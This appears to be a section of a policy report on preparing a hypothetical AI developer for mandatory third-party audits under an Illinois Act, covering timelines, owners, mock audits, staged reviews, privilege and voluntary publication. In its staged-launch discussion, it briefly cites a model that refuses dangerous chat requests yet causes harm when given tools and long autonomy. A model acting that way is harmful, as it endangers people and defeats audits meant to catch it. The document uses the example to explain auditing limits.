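The hypothetical company's five months cover only the search for a head of internal audit. The new head won't have a working team by the summer, so an outside firm has to help her with the dry run. The NYSE lets companies outsource internal audit, except to their independent auditor.

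Boards can move faster. In an example from Mondaq (2004), the NYSE's rules required a newly listed company to have a majority of independent directors on its audit committee within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. Six months therefore looks reasonable for setting up a new committee and holding its first two quarterly meetings.

### The calendar for a January start

In the table, "sourced" means that a published estimate for comparable work supports the duration, not that anyone has measured it at an AI developer.

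| Stage | Dates | Duration | Has to wait for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of record-keeping | From 4 January 2027 | 4 weeks to set up, then continuous | Nothing | Assumed |
| Appointment of owners | January | 2 weeks | Nothing | Assumed |
| Board committee | January–June | 6 months | Nothing | Assumed |
| Search for a head of internal audit | January–May | 5 months | Nothing | Assumed |
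| Gap review | January | 1 month | Nothing | Sourced: 2–6 weeks (Hicomply) |
| Rewriting of commitments | February–March | 2 months | Gap review | Assumed |
| Control design and building | March–May | 3 months | First month of rewriting | Sourced: 4–12 weeks (Hicomply), rounded up |
| Trial operation | June–August | 3 months | Controls | Sourced: 2–3 months (Hicomply) |
| Auditor selection and access terms | April–July | 4 months | Rewriting | Assumed |
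| Dry run | August–September | 2 months | Two months of trial operation; head of internal audit | Sourced: 1–3 months (Secure Controls Framework) |
| Repair | September–October | 2 months | First findings of the dry run | Assumed |
| Recheck | November | 1 month | Repair | Assumed |
| Audit period | 1 January–30 June 2028 | 6 months | Start of the framework duty | Sourced: at least 6 months suggested (Schneider Downs) |
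| Fieldwork | July–September 2028 | 3 months | End of the period | Assumed |
| Report | October 2028 | 1 month | Fieldwork | Assumed |
| Publication | By 30 November 2028 | 30 days | Receipt of the report on 31 October | Set by the Act |

Each stage also needs an owner and a test that shows whether it is finished.

| Stage | Owner | Output | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Chief technology officer | Deployment and access logs, model versions, raw test output | An outsider to the team can list last week's releases from the log |
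| Owners and board committee | Chief executive; chair of the board | Letters of appointment, a charter, minutes | Every commitment has one named owner, and the committee has met twice |
| Head of internal audit | Board's audit committee | A signed contract | She has started work and met the directors without managers |
| Gap review | Head of risk, with an outside firm | A list of commitments and the evidence for each | Staff have marked each one as evidenced, unevidenced or unclear |
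| Rewriting | Head of risk | A dated framework that the board has approved | Two people who did not draft it agree on ten test cases |
| Control design and trial operation | The owner of each control | Working controls and three months of records | The system refuses a release without a signature, and the records have no gaps |
| Auditor and access | Board's audit committee | A contract stating the period, assurance level and access | Internal audit can match a release with its risk assessment through the auditor's account |
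| Dry run | Head of internal audit | A mock audit report | It has a conclusion on every commitment, or a reason why none is possible |
| Repair and recheck | Control owners; head of internal audit | Changed controls | The test that failed now passes |
| Audit period | Control owners | Six months of records | 30 June has passed and the records have no gaps |
| Fieldwork and report | Lead auditor | The signed report | It contains the seven items that the Act requires |
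| Publication | General counsel | A summary and the redacted report | Both are online, and the state agency and the Attorney General have the report |

The longest chain consists of the gap review (one month), the first month of rewriting, the building of controls (three months), the first two months of trial operation, the first month of the dry run, the repairs (two months) and the recheck (one month). These add up to 11 months, so the company is ready on 30 November 2027, with one month of slack.

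Overlapping the stages in three places saves the other three months. Engineers start building controls for releases and internal use as soon as the company has settled its commitments on them, while others are still rewriting the other commitments. The dry run starts before trial operation ends, and repairs start before the dry run ends. These overlaps make mistakes more likely. For example, if someone changes the definition of "release" in late March, engineers may have to redo a month's work.

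One month is little slack, because if the dry run shows that a commitment is unworkable, the company might need a month to rewrite it and another to rebuild the control. If the controls took only four weeks to build, the slack would grow to about three months. The head of internal audit could arrive two months late without delaying anything. The company could wait until December to sign a contract with an auditor, but by then the best candidates might have signed with other developers.

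A six-month audit period allows a public report in 2028, but some controls may never have to run in that time. DeKock explains that a control that never ran doesn't count as a failure in a SOC 2 report, but the auditor has to describe its inactivity, which may raise questions. For example, if the company hasn't crossed its threshold for biological risk by June, its auditor could judge the controls triggered by that threshold only by their design and by drills.

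The second audit should cover July 2028 to June 2029, so that no months go unexamined. SOC 2 clients sometimes fill a gap between reports with a "bridge letter", in which management describes any changes to its controls. No auditor checks this letter, and Schneider Downs notes that it carries no assurance. Readers are unlikely to put much trust in a bridge letter from a developer that changes its models every few weeks.

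The schedule runs almost 23 months from the first day of work to the published report. The longest SOC 2 estimate that includes a readiness assessment is 18 months. Part of the difference is time set aside for repairs and for an unfamiliar kind of fieldwork.

### What to do first and what to leave

Engineers should start the logs in the first week, even though some of what they keep will turn out to be useless, because the company cannot recreate the records later. The company should start searching for the head of internal audit and the independent directors in the same week, because these searches take months but require little work.

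The Illinois Act provides an early test of the records. From January 2027, the company has to send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The logs are not good enough if staff have to search old messages to write the first summary in the spring.

The next priority is work that every likely regime would require. If the company has engineers for only one project in March, they should link each release to its risk assessment, because any of the likely auditors could use those links. A template for the redacted Illinois report would help only with Illinois, and nobody needs it before autumn 2028.

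The invented company can wait to choose formats and software because the standards are still changing. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and California must publish its criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 May. The company will still be building controls in May, so it can take both into account. Until then, it should store raw records in a form it can export to other systems. ISMS.online advertises preparation times 30 to 50 per cent shorter, apparently for customers of its software, but a tool built around one standard could slow the company down if auditors choose another.

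The time needed for repairs determines how late the dry run can start. If the repairs take October and November and the recheck takes December, the dry run has to start by 1 September. A company that waits until November will find its faults too late to fix them before the audit period begins.

### How to run the dry run

The dry run should be as close to the real audit as possible. The team uses only the documents and accounts that the auditor will get and may not ask an engineer for help when something is missing. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes a comparable service, a structured pre-audit review that reduces the risk of unexpected findings in the formal audit.

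The invented company's dry run takes eight weeks, divided as follows. The division is an assumption.

1. **Weeks 1 and 2.** The team reads the framework, interviews the owners and follows one release from the first request to deployment. None of this needs a long history of records.
2. **Weeks 3 and 4.** It tries out the auditor's accounts and lists every release since June.
3. **Weeks 5 and 6.** It checks all of these releases, about ten, and a random sample of 29 approvals for access to model weights.
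4. **Week 7.** It holds a drill with a false test result. It also tries to get a customer preview past the release control, because ten releases may not reveal a rare fault.
5. **Week 8.** It writes a mock report with all seven items that the Act requires, and the company's lawyers practise redacting it.

The team should pass on serious findings every week, since repairs begin in September. Design flaws should go first because they usually take longer to fix than a missed signature. The mock report also has to state whether the company "substantially complied". Directors can then find out in September 2027 whether they disagree about what that phrase means, more than a year before it appears in a public document.

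### A start in September 2027

A company that starts on 1 September 2027 has four months before the framework duty begins. The work takes 11 months even with the overlaps, so it would last until the end of July 2028.

The company could spend two weeks on the gap review, which is the shortest time Hicomply gives, then six weeks on rewriting and two months on controls. This uses all the available time, so the company has to drop the trial operation, the dry run and the repairs. An outside firm must handle internal audit, because a head of internal audit recruited in five months would not arrive until February. The company has to start looking for an auditor at once, before the commitments are clear, so the contract will need revising.

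The company will also be tempted to remove promises it can't prove it keeps. Removing a few may be more honest than starting the year in breach of them. But it should publish its reasons, and should not remove the rule on risk assessments just because its release log isn't ready.

If the audit covers January to June 2028, the auditor will probably find the faults that a dry run would have found. Her report will probably describe sensible controls that staff were still learning to use, several deviations, and at least one design flaw. She might be unable to conclude that the company substantially complied.

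The company could postpone the start of the audit period to July, which would let it hold the dry run in March and April and finish its repairs and recheck in June. The first report would look better, but it would leave out the six months in which the company was most likely to break its rules, and the public would not see it until spring 2029. Auditing the whole of 2028 would be better. That report would come out equally late, but readers could see the early failures and whether the repairs worked.

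### Ninety days

Suppose a newly covered developer does nothing until it qualifies on 1 January 2029. It must publish a framework that day, and its audit duty begins on 1 April. If it needs two weeks for a gap review and three to write the framework, it will be in breach for five weeks. That leaves about eight weeks to set up controls before the audit duty begins, and it will probably have to run many of them by hand. A four-month auditor search won't fit into the 90 days.

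An audit that covers a very short period would be of little use. In Schneider Downs' *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2*, an accountant doubts that one or two months can support reasonable assurance. The developer could instead agree on a period from April to September 2029. The first report would probably cover the design of the controls in more depth than their operation. If the report also covered January to March, it would have to note that the framework was missing in those months.

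If the records were too thin, the auditor might decline to reach a conclusion. The AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* gives American accountants a standard form for disclaiming an opinion because of a limit on their work. It is uncertain whether such a report would satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires a description of whether the developer has substantially complied. The Attorney General could argue that the company had not had a proper audit.

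| | January 2027 | September 2027 | Newly covered on 1 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the framework duty | 12 months | 4 months | None |
| Time before the audit duty | 12 months | 4 months | 90 days |
| What the company drops | Nothing, but three steps overlap | Trial operation, dry run, repairs, its own head of internal audit | The same, plus most automated controls and a thorough auditor search |
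| Suggested audit period | January–June 2028 | All of 2028 | April–September 2029 |
| Probable first report | Substantial compliance, with a few deviations | Early deviations and flaws in design; substantial compliance in doubt | Mostly about design, with little evidence of operation |

The last row is a judgement, because nobody has yet written a report under the Act. A company that starts early can still do badly if its managers ignore the dry run, and one that starts late may already have good logs from complying with California's law.

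### A full launch or a staged one

In a full launch, the company starts all its controls together and rehearses the whole audit once. In a staged launch, it builds and checks governance first, then systems such as access controls and monitoring, and finally the models. This choice applies only to the preparation, because the Illinois Act doesn't allow a company to comply in stages after 1 January 2028.

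The ratings that Gomez and colleagues give each kind of review support this order. The findings of a governance check in May should still be largely valid in January, but findings about models go out of date fastest, so reviews of models should come last. Gomez and colleagues also suggest that a company can sequence the reviews to avoid disrupting important releases. Starting the reviews in stages would give directors their first findings by early summer, whereas the full dry run would produce none before August.

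The main argument against staging is that a company can pass each check and still be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats a part as if it represented the whole. For instance, a model may refuse dangerous requests in a chat but cause harm once it can use tools and work alone for hours. A company may protect its public service well but leave the underlying model weights exposed. Separate reviews of governance, systems and models could miss problems like these, which arise where the parts interact.

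Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also has two stages, but auditors divide the work differently, reviewing documents and design first and operation second (Cloud Security Alliance, *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). The stages are usually 4 to 12 weeks apart, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. If the gap exceeds six months, auditors may have to repeat the first stage. A developer could adopt the same limit and recheck governance if more than six months pass before it finishes the work on its models.

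For a developer that starts in January, a mixture is probably best. The dry run can begin with governance and design in August and move on to systems in September. Model tests can wait until the November recheck, so that their results are still recent in January. The team should finish by tracing one release from the board's minutes to the version customers are using. A developer that starts in September has less choice, because it can check its governance before January but will have to examine its systems and models when the law already applies to them.

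### Whether to put the dry run under legal privilege

A dry run produces a list of the company's failures, which the company's lawyers may want to keep out of court. In American law, attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. If the lawyers commission the dry run to advise on compliance, the report may be protected. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a court could still see the log of unassessed releases.

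Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits, and warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. This risk exists even in 2027, because California already penalises developers that break their own frameworks and a dry run in August could uncover violations. Staff may also speak more openly if they believe the lawyers will keep what they say confidential.

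However, privilege makes the dry run less useful. Engineers need to read the findings to repair the controls, but the more people who see the report, the harder it is to defend as confidential legal advice. A court may also decide that the real purpose of the dry run was to improve the controls rather than to get legal advice. In 2028 the outside auditor will probably ask for the report. The Illinois Act gives her all materials reasonably necessary for her work and makes no express exception for privileged ones. The company will generally lose the privilege if it hands over the report, but she may suspect it is hiding something if it refuses.

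The company can avoid much of this difficulty by producing two documents. Internal audit writes an ordinary report on what it tested, what failed and who will fix it. The lawyers write a privileged memo on whether any failure broke the law and what to tell the authorities. The company has to arrange this before August, because it can't make an ordinary report privileged afterwards.

Privilege also doesn't let the company ignore what it has learned. If managers know that three releases had no risk assessment, they can hardly claim in good faith that every release had one, and doing so could violate the Illinois ban on misleading statements.

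### Whether to publish a voluntary first audit

The company could also have an outside auditor examine it in 2027 and publish the result, a year before audits become mandatory. Customers and legislators would learn something about its controls, and the auditor would gain experience in a field that has very little. With no legal deadline to meet, the company could find out how much it needs to redact.

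Publishing a critical report could help a regulator or a competitor, while companies that publish nothing avoid the embarrassment. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests only if they come from an audit under Section 10(d). A voluntary audit in 2027 would probably fall outside that exemption, so the company should not assume that anything it gives the state will stay secret.

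Readers should treat published audits with caution, because if companies publish only favourable ones, the industry will look better than it is. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication, so a clean report may describe a company that was in poor condition three months earlier. A developer can make its report more credible by announcing, before the audit starts, that it will publish the result whatever it is. The report should list the problems the company has fixed as well as those that remain.

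The invented company would do better to publish a short outside report on the design of its controls on one day in December 2027, after the repairs, than to publish the dry run. The dry run is meant to find as many faults as possible, and staff who expect it to be published may be less willing to help find them. The report's title and summary should make clear that the auditor did not test whether the controls worked over time. The company will have to weigh the report against its only month of slack, because the same people would be answering the auditor's questions and preparing for January.
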